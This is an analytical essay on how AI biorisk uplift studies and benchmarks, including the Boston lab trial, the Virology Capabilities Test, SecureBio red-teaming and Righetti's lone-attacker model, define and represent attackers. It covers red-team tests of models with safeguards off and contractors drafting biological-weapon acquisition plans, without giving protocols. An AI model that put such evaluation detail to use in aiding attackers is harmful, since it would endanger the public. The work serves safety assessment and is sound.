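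### Six trials since 2024

The early trials tested models that are now obsolete. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest organised researchers into small teams, or "cells", that planned fictional attacks. Meta, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), used pairs of people it classed as low-skill or moderate-skill. None of these studies found a statistically significant benefit, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce.

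The studies represented different types of attacker, so together their results don't provide strong evidence about any one type. In OpenAI's study, experts gained slightly more from GPT-4 than students did. The difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the common assumption that AI helps beginners most.

The three recent trials are Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4 and the novice studies by Hong and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises the Anthropic test. In all six trials, the comparison group could use the internet but not the AI system.

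| Trial | Participants | Size | Time allowed | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2024) | Biologists with doctorates; students with some university biology | 50 of each | A session of several hours | Accuracy of written answers, out of 10 | Experts +0.88, students +0.25; neither significant |
| RAND (2024) | Researchers in small teams | Cells of about three | Up to 80 hours each, over seven weeks | Experts' rating of a written plan | No significant difference |
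| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | People classed as low-skill or moderate-skill | Pairs | Six hours | Experts' rating of a written plan | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Contractors from two outside firms | 8–10 per group | Up to two days | Graded written plan | About 2.5 times the control group's score, from very small groups |
| Hong and colleagues (2026) | Adults with at most two weeks' practice in the relevant techniques | 153 | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Completing three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
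| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | People with little or no experience of complex biological experiments | 57 | 90 minutes for most questions, 13 hours for the longest task | Accuracy on biology questions and computing tasks | About 5% without AI, over 17% with it; odds ratio 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |

Only Hong and colleagues had participants do hands-on work. They note that earlier hands-on studies were rare and were either small (ten participants or fewer) or short.

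### Eight weeks at the bench

Hong and colleagues designed their trial around a beginner with no one to ask for help. They told participants what to achieve but not how, and gave them a stock list that mixed the right materials with irrelevant ones. Participants could read online forums but not post on them. All five tasks used harmless materials, and three of them formed the core sequence. The AI group could use the leading chatbots of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

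Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it. These counts are so small that they are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

The researchers had expected many more successes. They planned the trial assuming that 19% would finish without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. At the success rate they saw, they had little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that AI made no difference.

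Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. Their best estimate was that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely for these people, with these AI models, over eight weeks.

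The AI group also got further before failing. The researchers monitored 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance. It became significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session, but leaving out the dropouts weakens the protection that random assignment gives, and this was one of several comparisons. At most, I think these results show that chatbots probably helped beginners to start and make progress, but did not get many more of them to the end.

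The success of people without AI matters for the older dispute over deskilling. Growing cells takes sterile technique and a trained eye, which people usually learn from a mentor, and Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to struggle. More than half of those with only the internet succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which suggests that videos can teach some of the skill that written protocols leave out.

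Using the chatbots also lowered participants' opinion of them. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Ten people and two hundred questions

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the ten people whose backgrounds the researchers called non-STEM together answered roughly 200 short questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The 47 programmers with STEM backgrounds typically did one longer computing task each, either with or without AI.

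The labels were applied loosely. The people who answered the short questions included a computer science student and someone who had studied computer networking. The researchers describe their participants as ranging from students to "expert red teamers", people who test AI systems by trying to make them misbehave. A red teamer can be a novice in biology but is hardly a typical member of the public.

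The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. The odds of a right answer were 1 to 19 for novices without AI, who were 5% accurate, and about 1 to 5 for novices with AI, who were 17% accurate. Accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, which is a large gain, but the novices with AI still got more than four-fifths of their answers wrong.

Zhang and colleagues could estimate the effect fairly precisely because they had many answers. Those answers came from few people, though, so the study is better evidence about what happens across many questions than about how much novices vary. Another ten people might have gained noticeably more or less. The same people also worked both with and without AI, so anything they learned from a chatbot could have helped them later without one, which would make the measured benefit too small.

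AI gave no advantage in one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology exercise. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the scientific paper on which the exercise was based, and the group without AI scored 58%, against 53% for the group with it. They suspect that supplying the paper removed the need to search for information, which a chatbot would have helped with. This is plausible, but they also accidentally left out part of the instructions for that exercise, so its result is weak evidence.

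On most of the question sets, the AI models did better alone than the novices did with them. About 83% of the participants with AI tried to check its output, and some presumably rejected correct answers as a result. A lazier or more trusting user might therefore have scored higher, so the average participant may be the wrong person to measure when assessing the worst case.

### How both novice studies can be right

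A chatbot can greatly improve a person's written answers but help much less with lab work. Someone at a bench has to carry out the answer, notice when it goes wrong and try again.

Suppose a laboratory job needs a correct plan and two practical steps. A beginner without AI has a 5% chance of getting the plan right and a 40% chance at each practical step, so the chance of finishing is 0.8%. If AI raises the chance of a correct plan to 17% but doesn't help with the practical steps, the chance of finishing becomes 2.7%, more than three times as high. In a trial with 77 people in each group, however, we would expect about two successes with AI and one or none without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

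The real participants' chances were different, but the example shows that a large gain in knowledge can occur alongside an inconclusive laboratory result. The partial progress that Hong and colleagues recorded also suggests this.

Their participants also got worse information from chatbots than the online study would suggest. In one task, the AI group requested its first materials sooner than the others but was no more likely to request the right ones, because the models frequently made mistakes that beginners couldn't spot. Heavier users of the chatbots did no better at growing cells than lighter users. The comparison groups differed too. One had eight weeks with YouTube and a laboratory to practise in, which is a much better substitute for a chatbot than the other's 90 minutes with a search engine.

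Which of the two results is the better guide depends on what is stopping the attacker. For a beginner who has never worked in a laboratory, the Boston trial is much better. Better answers could matter more to the lone operator, who already has the practical skills. But Zhang and colleagues tested English graduates and programmers, who might gain more from a chatbot than the lone operator would because they start with less expertise. Of the six trials, only OpenAI's recruited a group of experienced laboratory biologists, and it tested GPT-4.

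### Anthropic's trials from Opus 4 onward

Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 was far smaller than either novice study, but it contributed directly to a decision about safeguards. Contractors wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The AI group used a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic reported that people with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people with only basic internet access.

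The trial supports little beyond Anthropic's precautionary decision on the lower threshold. With eight to ten people in a group, one or two unusually able participants can shift the average a lot. The contractors did not have to acquire anything, so no supplier could refuse them. Like Zhang and colleagues' result, this one is evidence about work on paper, and the Boston trial gives reason to doubt that such gains carry over fully to the laboratory.

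Accounts of the trial differ about whom the contractors represented. Zhang and colleagues call it a novice trial. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, says the model was better than earlier ones at advising novices. The Future of Life Institute's summary identifies SepalAI and Mercor as the firms that supplied the contractors but doesn't describe the contractors' education. Any who had biology degrees could fit Anthropic's phrase about STEM backgrounds and still be ineligible for the Boston trial.

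This vagueness is common. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of how researchers run these trials, cites the Opus 4 system card as an example of published results that omit important details of method for safety reasons. One researcher interviewed for the study said it was often hard to tell from such documents whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something. Developers have good reason to keep the questions and answers secret, but disclosing how many participants had a biology degree seems unlikely to help an attacker.

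Anthropic has since run trials for its upper threshold as well. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a virology uplift trial under ASL-4, the level of safeguards that Anthropic then associated with more capable attackers. Participants in such a trial should represent people with real expertise, so its result is not directly comparable to that of the Opus 4 trial, even though Anthropic calls both uplift trials.

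In the later exercise with expert teams using Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated how long the teams' work would have taken without the model. This is cheaper than paying a second group of experts to do the work unaided, but it relies on the graders' judgment instead of a measurement. Such judgments can be wrong, as forecasters' confident predictions about the Boston trial were.

### Paid, law-abiding and in no danger

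Participants differ from attackers in ways that can distort both the share of people who succeed and the gap between those with AI and those without. The effect on the share is usually easier to guess.

The wage that kept people coming to the Boston trial probably raised the success rate in both groups. It may also have hidden one of AI's benefits. A chatbot might keep a discouraged person going by suggesting what to try next, but researchers won't see much of this among people who are paid to come back anyway.

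Poorly motivated participants could produce the opposite error. Someone with no stake in the result may not bother to read for an hour but will readily ask a chatbot, so AI would look more useful than it is to an attacker who would have done the reading. Zhang and colleagues paid participants $28 or $50 an hour, and most of those who answered written questions got nothing extra for a right answer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that incentives may dramatically affect performance. But Paskov and colleagues point out that rewarding success also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat by using AI.

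The participants were also cooperative. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who refused to follow the laboratory's safety rules or to accept random assignment. People who turn up on time and follow rules are probably better than average at careful laboratory work, and perhaps more willing to follow a chatbot's instructions step by step. Both traits would make the trial overstate what an erratic or suspicious attacker could do. A fanatic, however, might be just as disciplined as the participants and more determined.

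The limited hours, by contrast, probably made the trial understate how many determined beginners would eventually succeed. The Boston sessions came to 156 hours and the researchers banned homework, whereas an attacker could study every evening for a year. It is uncertain how more time would change the gap between the AI group and the group without AI. The gap would shrink if AI mainly makes people faster, because the other group would catch up, but it would grow if AI gets people past obstacles where the others stay stuck. The trial ended with the AI group further along but not finishing more often, which fits either possibility.

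None of the trials reproduced an attacker's fear of discovery. A participant can ask a company's chatbot a blunt question or upload a photograph of a failed experiment without worrying about who might read it. An attacker might ask vaguely or not at all and get less useful help, so the trials may overstate uplift. But an attacker who is afraid to consult a human expert also needs a chatbot's help more. Hong and colleagues imitated this isolation from experts.

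Their participants also faced no safety filters. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study used models with safeguards, and about 90% gave no sign of difficulty with them. That figure is inferred from what participants wrote afterwards, which is weak evidence because some may have had difficulty without mentioning it. They also risked nothing if a model refused or a company flagged their account.

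Participants did not choose the project, either. Real attackers can choose one that suits their skills and switch to an easier one if it fails. Assigning everyone the same tasks therefore tends to understate how many people could do *some* kind of harm. It also leaves out any help AI might give in choosing a project. The Livermore physicists had the reverse problem, since they were free to choose and picked the more interesting design over the easier one.

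Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and never asked participants to combine the separate tasks into one project. These omissions must raise the success rate above what a beginner would achieve starting from nothing, but the trial did not measure whether AI would help much with the missing work. A trial can therefore overstate a novice's chance of success while understating uplift, and correcting one error would not correct the other.

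### What researchers who run the trials recommend

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such trials or were running them in the summer of 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies. Six mainly concerned biology, and seven tried to assess worst-case misuse. Half of the studies had 110 participants or fewer. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, despite repeated invitations to others, so the account mostly reflects academic and independent research. Hong is also an author of this paper, so it is not fully independent of the Boston trial.

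The interviewees saw recruitment as a central limit on what the trials can show. Recruiting can be too expensive even when the work being studied is lawful. One interviewee had studied law students because lawyers' time cost too much.

People's skill with AI changes quickly, so a "novice" at biology in 2028 may be a very experienced user of AI. The interviewee from an AI company thought that a person who had never used a chatbot would gain little from one, but might succeed after six months of learning. Another interviewee complained that people confuse how well people use AI today with how well they would use a newly released model after several years of practice. A trial measures the first, but safety decisions usually depend on the second.

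The AI systems also change during the trials. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 eleven days later, and Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through. This is realistic, since an attacker would switch to a better model too, but it means neither study measured the effect of one fixed system. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee researchers access to unchanged versions.

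Keeping AI from the comparison group is harder than keeping a new drug from patients, because anyone can open a chatbot at home. Four of the 76 people in the Boston comparison group admitted using AI occasionally, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The interviewees proposed lending participants restricted laptops and offering an amnesty at the end, so that people who cheated can say so without losing their pay. Another problem is that participants always know whether they have AI, because nobody has found a convincing placebo for a chatbot, and what they expect from it may change how they work.

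The proposed remedies for recruitment itself are weaker. One is to study companies that release a product to some customers before others, so that researchers can compare real users with and without it. This would work well for studying accountants, but a company can't stage a release among terrorists. Another is to try out a study with AI agents playing the participants, which could reveal a badly designed task cheaply but could not show how a frightened or angry person behaves. Statistical adjustment after the trial can correct for having too many undergraduates in the sample, but it can't make up for having no attackers.

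Researchers also disagree about what the trials are for. After test runs with volunteers, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies, which should describe in detail how AI changes what people do. The Boston trial partly supports this, since its record of 22 steps was more informative than a comparison of four successes with five. But a developer deciding whether to restrict a model needs some idea of the size of the effect, which description alone won't provide. More modestly, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks researchers to state what their experiment was too small to detect.

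Trial size matters especially because, as Paskov and colleagues observe, policy decisions often depend on rare rather than average behaviour, and a small trial will probably miss the rare beginner who could do the work. Researchers could instead screen thousands of people with a cheap test and send only the most promising to the laboratory. The test might measure nonverbal reasoning, since Hong and colleagues found that, among participants without AI, those who scored higher on it were more likely to succeed at growing cells. This group would not represent typical novices, so anyone using the result would need to know how rare its members are.

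## Expert baselines and imagined novices in model tests

Questioning a model is much cheaper than recruiting people, so developers test many of a model's abilities without participants. They give the model questions or computing tasks and compare its score with that of human experts. Nobody represents the attacker in such a test. Whoever interprets the score decides what kind of attacker the model could help, and often chooses a novice even though no novices were tested.

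### The Virology Capabilities Test

Anterola and colleagues report that both OpenAI and Anthropic use the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed with academic partners. Each question describes a problem in a virology experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Contributors had to have at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged just under six years. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

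The comparison experts were virologists too. SecureBio gave each of them questions in areas they had named as their specialities. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* adds that they had not helped to write or review those questions. They averaged 22.1% even with internet access, according to the technology site eWeek.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. The table gives some later scores, including those from SecureBio's GPT-5.5 assessment and *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

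| Model | Date | Score | Comparison experts it outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release version) | April 2026 | 52.0% | All |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% | All |

It is odd that specialists score only 22% in their own specialities. This is partly because an answer counts as right when it matches what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying this consensus and that models are surprisingly good at it. Yet these virologists presumably do successful research in the laboratory, where they can look again, repeat the experiment or ask a colleague. A model that outscores them therefore isn't necessarily better at getting an experiment to work.

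### From a test score to a more capable novice

The title of the AI Frontiers article expresses the common inference that if a model answers virology questions better than virologists do, people who use it will gain expert-level skills. For a novice, this inference leaves out at least three steps.

First, to ask the right question, a novice must notice that an experiment has failed, work out which details matter and describe them. The virologists who wrote the test questions had already done this. SecureBio partly accepts the objection but replies that tutorials, manuals and the same AI models can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, where the expert advice becomes useful. This is a reasonable reply for beginners who know they are stuck, but not for those who haven't noticed that anything is wrong. The person who could use the answers most directly already has a working laboratory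 and an experiment under way, which fits a doctoral student or Tucker and Zilinskas's lone operator much better than a novice.

The novice must also recognise a wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol gets nearly half the questions wrong. Suppose a project runs into five problems as hard as those in the test, and a novice follows the model's first suggestion each time. If the model's errors are independent, all five suggestions will be right only about one time in twenty. A specialist who could reject the bad suggestions would do much better with the same model. The novice can also try again, but each mistake uses up time and materials. The example may understate the novice's chances, since an answer that the test marks wrong could still be partly useful.

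Finally, someone has to carry out the work, which is where most participants in the Boston laboratory trial failed, with or without AI.

SecureBio dropped from its test the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, so unaided beginners should do badly on those that remain. A chatbot's advantage over a search engine would therefore probably look larger on this test than on a typical set of laboratory problems.

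A model's own score can overestimate or underestimate how well a novice will do with it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI mostly did worse than the AI models did alone. But Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI risk, points to an OpenAI test of long biology questions in which novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o's help, although GPT-4o alone may have scored close to zero. The blog takes these figures from separate OpenAI documents and warns that the questions or the marking may have changed between them. If the figures are comparable, a person who breaks up a problem and asks follow-up questions can get far more out of a model than its own score suggests.

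One of SecureBio's aims for 2026, according to its *2025 in Review*, is to better understand how improved model performance changes real-world risk.

### What failing a test can rule out

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and said that the model could help experts plan a CBRN attack but could not meaningfully help novices. The company reasoned that making such a weapon takes hands-on laboratory skills that models cannot replace. It was developing a laboratory study to check this but released the model before the study finished. In the meantime, it relied on three multiple-choice tests.

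Planned Obsolescence argued that these tests would support OpenAI's claim only if they were clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and the model clearly failed them. If a model can't find the mistake in a simple written protocol, it is unlikely to guide a beginner through a real experiment. Passing the same test proves little, because the beginner would still have to do the experiment.

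The research organisation FutureHouse wrote two of the tests, and the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the other.

| Test | Experts' score | o1-preview's score | Why the result doesn't rule out help to novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in laboratory protocols | About 79%, with Google | 81% | The model did about as well as the experts |
| Gryphon's test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Not reported | 69% (near-final version) | Without an expert score, nobody can say that the model failed |
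| Cloning Scenarios: planning work with DNA in several steps | 60%, with specialist software | 39% (near-final version) | The test may be harder than the help a novice needs |

The model did clearly worse than the experts only on Cloning Scenarios, which FutureHouse designed to test whether AI could assist professional biologists in new research. Experts typically needed 10 to 60 minutes per question. The model had to answer in one attempt without the experts' software, so a novice working through the problem with the model might have done better than the model did alone.

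The blog showed that OpenAI's evidence did not rule out o1-preview helping a novice, but it did not show that the model could. Such help is harder to rule out for newer models, because when a model passes all the easy tests, there is no failure to cite as evidence that it can't help. Anterola and colleagues sketched a minimum biological threshold that treated expert-level performance on the Virology Capabilities Test as "a precondition here, not a trigger", because models had already reached it. Their threshold would depend on evidence that AI helps with the stages limited by materials and practical skill.

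One response is to write harder questions. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (August 2026), found that many existing tasks were no longer informative. Some difficult tasks still separated better models from worse ones, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are only "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks".

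Harder questions may also be relevant to a different kind of attacker. SecureBio's World-Class Bio test has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%. That result bears on Anthropic's upper threshold, which concerns whether AI can replace a missing specialist. A novice trying to keep cells alive doesn't need most of this knowledge. Test writers are also running out of people to write and check the questions. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* explains that experts can't supply reliable answers once models outperform the best of them.

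### One score for several attackers

Some assessors define types of attacker but still test only the model. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists four types, from a group with hundreds of researchers down to a novice with basic equipment at home and a biology education below undergraduate level. This novice has less education than Anthropic's novice.

The laboratory connected its scores to these people by relying on an earlier expert judgement that help with troubleshooting would give "significant uplift" to novices, highly skilled individuals and groups with tens of researchers. It acknowledged that experiments with people would be more direct. The same score therefore counts as evidence about both a beginner at home and a postdoctoral researcher, but it does not show which of them would gain more. The laboratory concluded only that it could not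 rule out that most of the models needed stronger precautions.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also uses one set of tests of knowledge and experimental design to help judge two catastrophic outcomes. Meta's policy distinguishes low- and moderate-skill attackers from high-skill ones, but a model's score on a shared test is the same whoever the attacker is.

Researchers also test AI agents, which carry out tasks with software instead of only giving advice. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents could start using specialised biology software, and concluded that this could lower the expertise people need to use it. Agent tests give more direct evidence of what a novice could do than tests of advice, because the agent does some of the work itself, but the user still has to choose a sensible task and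 judge the result.

Small errors in a model's output can determine which users it helps. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the kind of computer-based biology tasks that used to require experienced biologists. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 did better than the median expert on this benchmark but sometimes made simple coding errors, such as wrong indentation. A programmer who knew no biology would fix such an error in seconds, while a biologist who had never programmed might be stuck.

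RAND's *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, published in 2026, warns that the meaning of such results depends on design choices that are "often implicit or under-documented". The assumed user is one of these choices, and the remedy is to state that person's expertise and resources. For the Virology Capabilities Test, the statement might read "a person with a working laboratory who can carry out standard methods, notice a failure and describe it." This would be easy to add, and few readers would mistake such a person for a novice. Researchers could also use the description to decide whom to recruit for a test of whether such a person would succeed, which the statement alone wouldn't show.

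### Specialists who judge for others

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and judge what an attacker would gain from it. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio had three of its own staff, with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spend about 22 hours with two pre-release versions. The model's answers tended to cover concepts but leave out practical details. The testers thought this "likely limits uplift for novice actors", but that the conceptual discussion might still help experienced ones, for example by showing them where their research was likely to get stuck.

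The reviewers could judge the model's help to experienced people much better than its help to novices. They could tell whether an answer would have saved them work, but they had to imagine how a novice would use it. Their conclusion about novices also depended on the model's refusals, so it is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the same model if the refusals failed.

The choice of specialists also affects the result. GPT-5.5 refused so often in two of the reviewers' own fields of virology that they struggled to assess its knowledge. It answered more readily outside virology, where they found it consistently strong and accurate. A panel of only virologists might therefore have learned less about the model's abilities than a panel of gut microbiologists. Some findings also depend on what a particular reviewer knows. The model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a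 real study. SecureBio's reviewers could recognise the match only because they knew about the study before its publication.

Specialists can misjudge beginners in either direction. They may miss a gap in an answer because they fill it without thinking, or dismiss an explanation as obvious when a beginner needs it. For instance, the experts and forecasters surveyed before the Boston trial expected far more beginners to succeed than actually did.

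SecureBio's specialists tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. They reported "meaningful expert uplift", though the model still needed a person's judgement. The published summary gives no separate verdict on novices. This result is hard to compare with the one for GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5 refused many of its reviewers' questions. Having several specialists independently rate the same conversations would at least show how much the verdict depends on the reviewer.

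### Questions in a novice's voice

An easier method is to write questions as a beginner might and see how the model replies. For *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, Richter (2026) wrote 73 harmless science questions in novice-level language, on subjects from food science to astronomy. He put all of them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and a smaller set to Meta's Muse Spark. He counted the numerical details in each reply, such as times, temperatures and volumes, as a measure of how useful the model would be in practice. Among the three models given all 73 questions, Gemini scored highest on 78% of them.

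This method can show whether a model gives fuller answers to people who sound like specialists, if the tester asks the same question as a specialist and as a beginner. It is also easy to repeat with each new model. But Richter's count measures how many numbers a reply contains, not whether they are right or whether a beginner could use them. It counts a temperature given in both Celsius and Fahrenheit twice and misses numbers written as words, such as "fifty times". Gemini's lead is probably due in part to its longer replies, which averaged 3,400 characters, compared with 2,000 for ChatGPT and 1,700 for Claude.

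Better marking would solve only some of these problems. Richter designed each question so that a good answer would contain numbers, which means he already knew roughly what a good answer looked like. A real novice may ask about the wrong thing, leave out the detail that matters, or misunderstand the reply and base the next question on that mistake. Researchers could make the questions more realistic by reusing ones that beginners typed during an uplift trial. Even then, the questions would come from a different experiment, and the test wouldn't show how a novice might misread the model's answers.

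## How the choice of attacker changes a risk estimate

To turn a test score or trial result into a risk estimate, Anterola and colleagues multiply three quantities:

*Expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success*

The harm that AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. Expected harm is an average. If an attack that would kill a million people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year, even though in almost every year nobody would die.

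The archetype affects all three terms. Novices are so numerous that even a tiny rate of attempts produces some, but each attempt will probably fail. Experts are far fewer, but they succeed much more often, and their successful attacks might do more harm. An assessor who picks one archetype is therefore making assumptions about every term, often without writing down a number.

### An invented example

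Suppose there are a million novices and 10,000 experts, and one person in a million in each group attempts an attack each year. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Attempts per year | 1 | 0.01 |
| Chance of success without AI | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance of success with AI | 0.2% | 12% |
| Extra successes per year | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

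AI adds one successful novice attack every 1,000 years and one successful expert attack every 5,000 years, so novices add more risk if every successful attack does equal harm. If an expert's success does ten times as much harm, the added expert attacks do as much harm as one novice attack every 500 years, which is twice the novices' own contribution. Experts would also add more risk than novices if the harm were equal but experts were ten times as likely to try.

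The experts' success rate rose from 10% to 12%, and the novices' rose from 0.1% to 0.2%. Someone who saw only these rates could conclude that the experts gained more, because their increase was larger in percentage points, or that the novices did, because their rate doubled.

AI might also change the number of attempts. If novices heard that chatbots helped and tried twice as often, their successes would rise from 0.001 a year to 0.004. That increase would be three times the one in the table, even though the AI system would be no more helpful to any individual.

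Anterola and colleagues' model of cyberattacks is also sensitive to the choice of attacker, and its figures have some basis in data. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). The researchers calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. About 73% of this increase comes from the two least skilled of their five tiers of attacker, who mostly use methods such as phishing emails and ready-made malicious software.

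Most of these attacks cause far less than the $1 billion in damage from a single incident that California's law treats as catastrophic. A regulator concerned with total annual losses would therefore worry most about unskilled criminals, while one trying to prevent a single disaster would worry about skilled ones. The researchers acknowledge that the large share for unskilled attackers is a modelling choice, because they divided losses among types of attack so that the total came to $500 billion. They also left out AI's help to defenders, which they think is most advanced against unskilled attacks. If that help offset half of the extra harm from the two lowest tiers, the total would fall to about $43 billion.

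### Multiplying along the attack chain

An attacker has to complete every stage of the attack chain, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each stage. Suppose an attack has three stages, and a novice has an 80% chance of completing the first, 1% the second and 50% the third. The novice's chance of completing all three is 0.4%. If AI made success at the first stage certain, that overall chance would rise to 0.5%.

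With the same help, the overall chance of success for an expert who had an 80% chance at the first stage and 50% at each of the others would rise from 20% to 25%. Both attackers' chances rise by a quarter, but over a thousand attempts by each group, the help produces one extra success among the novices and 50 among the experts.

The novice's small gain is reassuring, but Anterola and colleagues warn that it may not stay small, because better design tools and laboratory automation could make the physical stages easier. If the novice's chance of success at the second stage rose from 1% to 10%, the overall chance would rise tenfold, to 4%.

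Alternative routes also raise an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a stage can be completed in three ways, each with a 10% chance of working. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one works is 27%. An analyst who considered only one route would put the stage at 10% and make the whole attack look much harder than it is. Anterola and colleagues think that two of their six stages have such alternatives, so simply multiplying the stage probabilities gives a lower bound on the attacker's chance of success.

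How much alternative routes help depends on the attacker. A funded team can try three routes at once, while a lone novice may run out of money and patience after one. The novice's failures on different routes are also likely to share a cause, such as poor technique. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the right structure for the calculation probably varies with the type of attacker, and that experts still disagree about it.

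A broad label such as "novice" can also make a risk estimate too low when the people it covers differ a lot in skill. Imagine 100 novices facing two stages. One is talented and has a 50% chance at each, and the other 99 have no chance at either. The average chance is 0.5% per stage, and multiplying the averages gives 0.0025%. The true average chance of completing both is 0.25%, a hundred times higher, because only the talented novice can pass the first stage, and that person has a 50% chance at the second. To avoid this error, researchers need to estimate how many of those who complete the first stage would also complete the second. They can't get that figure from an experiment that tests each stage on a fresh group of novices.

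*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more flexible structure: Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives. The paper also argues that an attacker's skill no longer predicts how complex an attack will be, because AI can supply expertise the attacker lacks. If so, a tier based on what attackers can do unaided would poorly predict their chance of success.

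### Righetti's model of the lone attacker

Righetti applied this kind of calculation to epidemics that a "lone wolf" causes deliberately and that kill more than 10,000 people. The term "lone wolf" covers one to five people acting without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to help them. This suits a study of AI's effect, but the result covers only part of the total biological risk.

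The model multiplies six numbers: Righetti's head count, his three rates (for ability, practical obstacles and intent), the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and the average number of deaths if it does. Righetti puts the chance at 20% and the average at 2.5 million deaths. A person counts as trying only if they put in at least a month of effort.

He then imagines an AI system that passes two tests. In the first, a three-month trial finds the ten-point rise in STEM graduates' laboratory success that Righetti treats as a warning sign. In the second, it helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges considers satisfactory. The table shows Righetti's central inputs before and after. The last column, calculated from those inputs, shows each group's share of the risk.

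| Group | People | Could do the laboratory work | Could overcome obstacles | Would try each year, per million | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 | 74% → 21% |
| STEM bachelor's degree | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 19% → 60% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 6% → 18% |

Righetti concludes that the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. His 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% before the rise and 0.15% to 13% after it. Expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He assumes that nobody adds new safeguards. The web summary of his report gives a smaller increase, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

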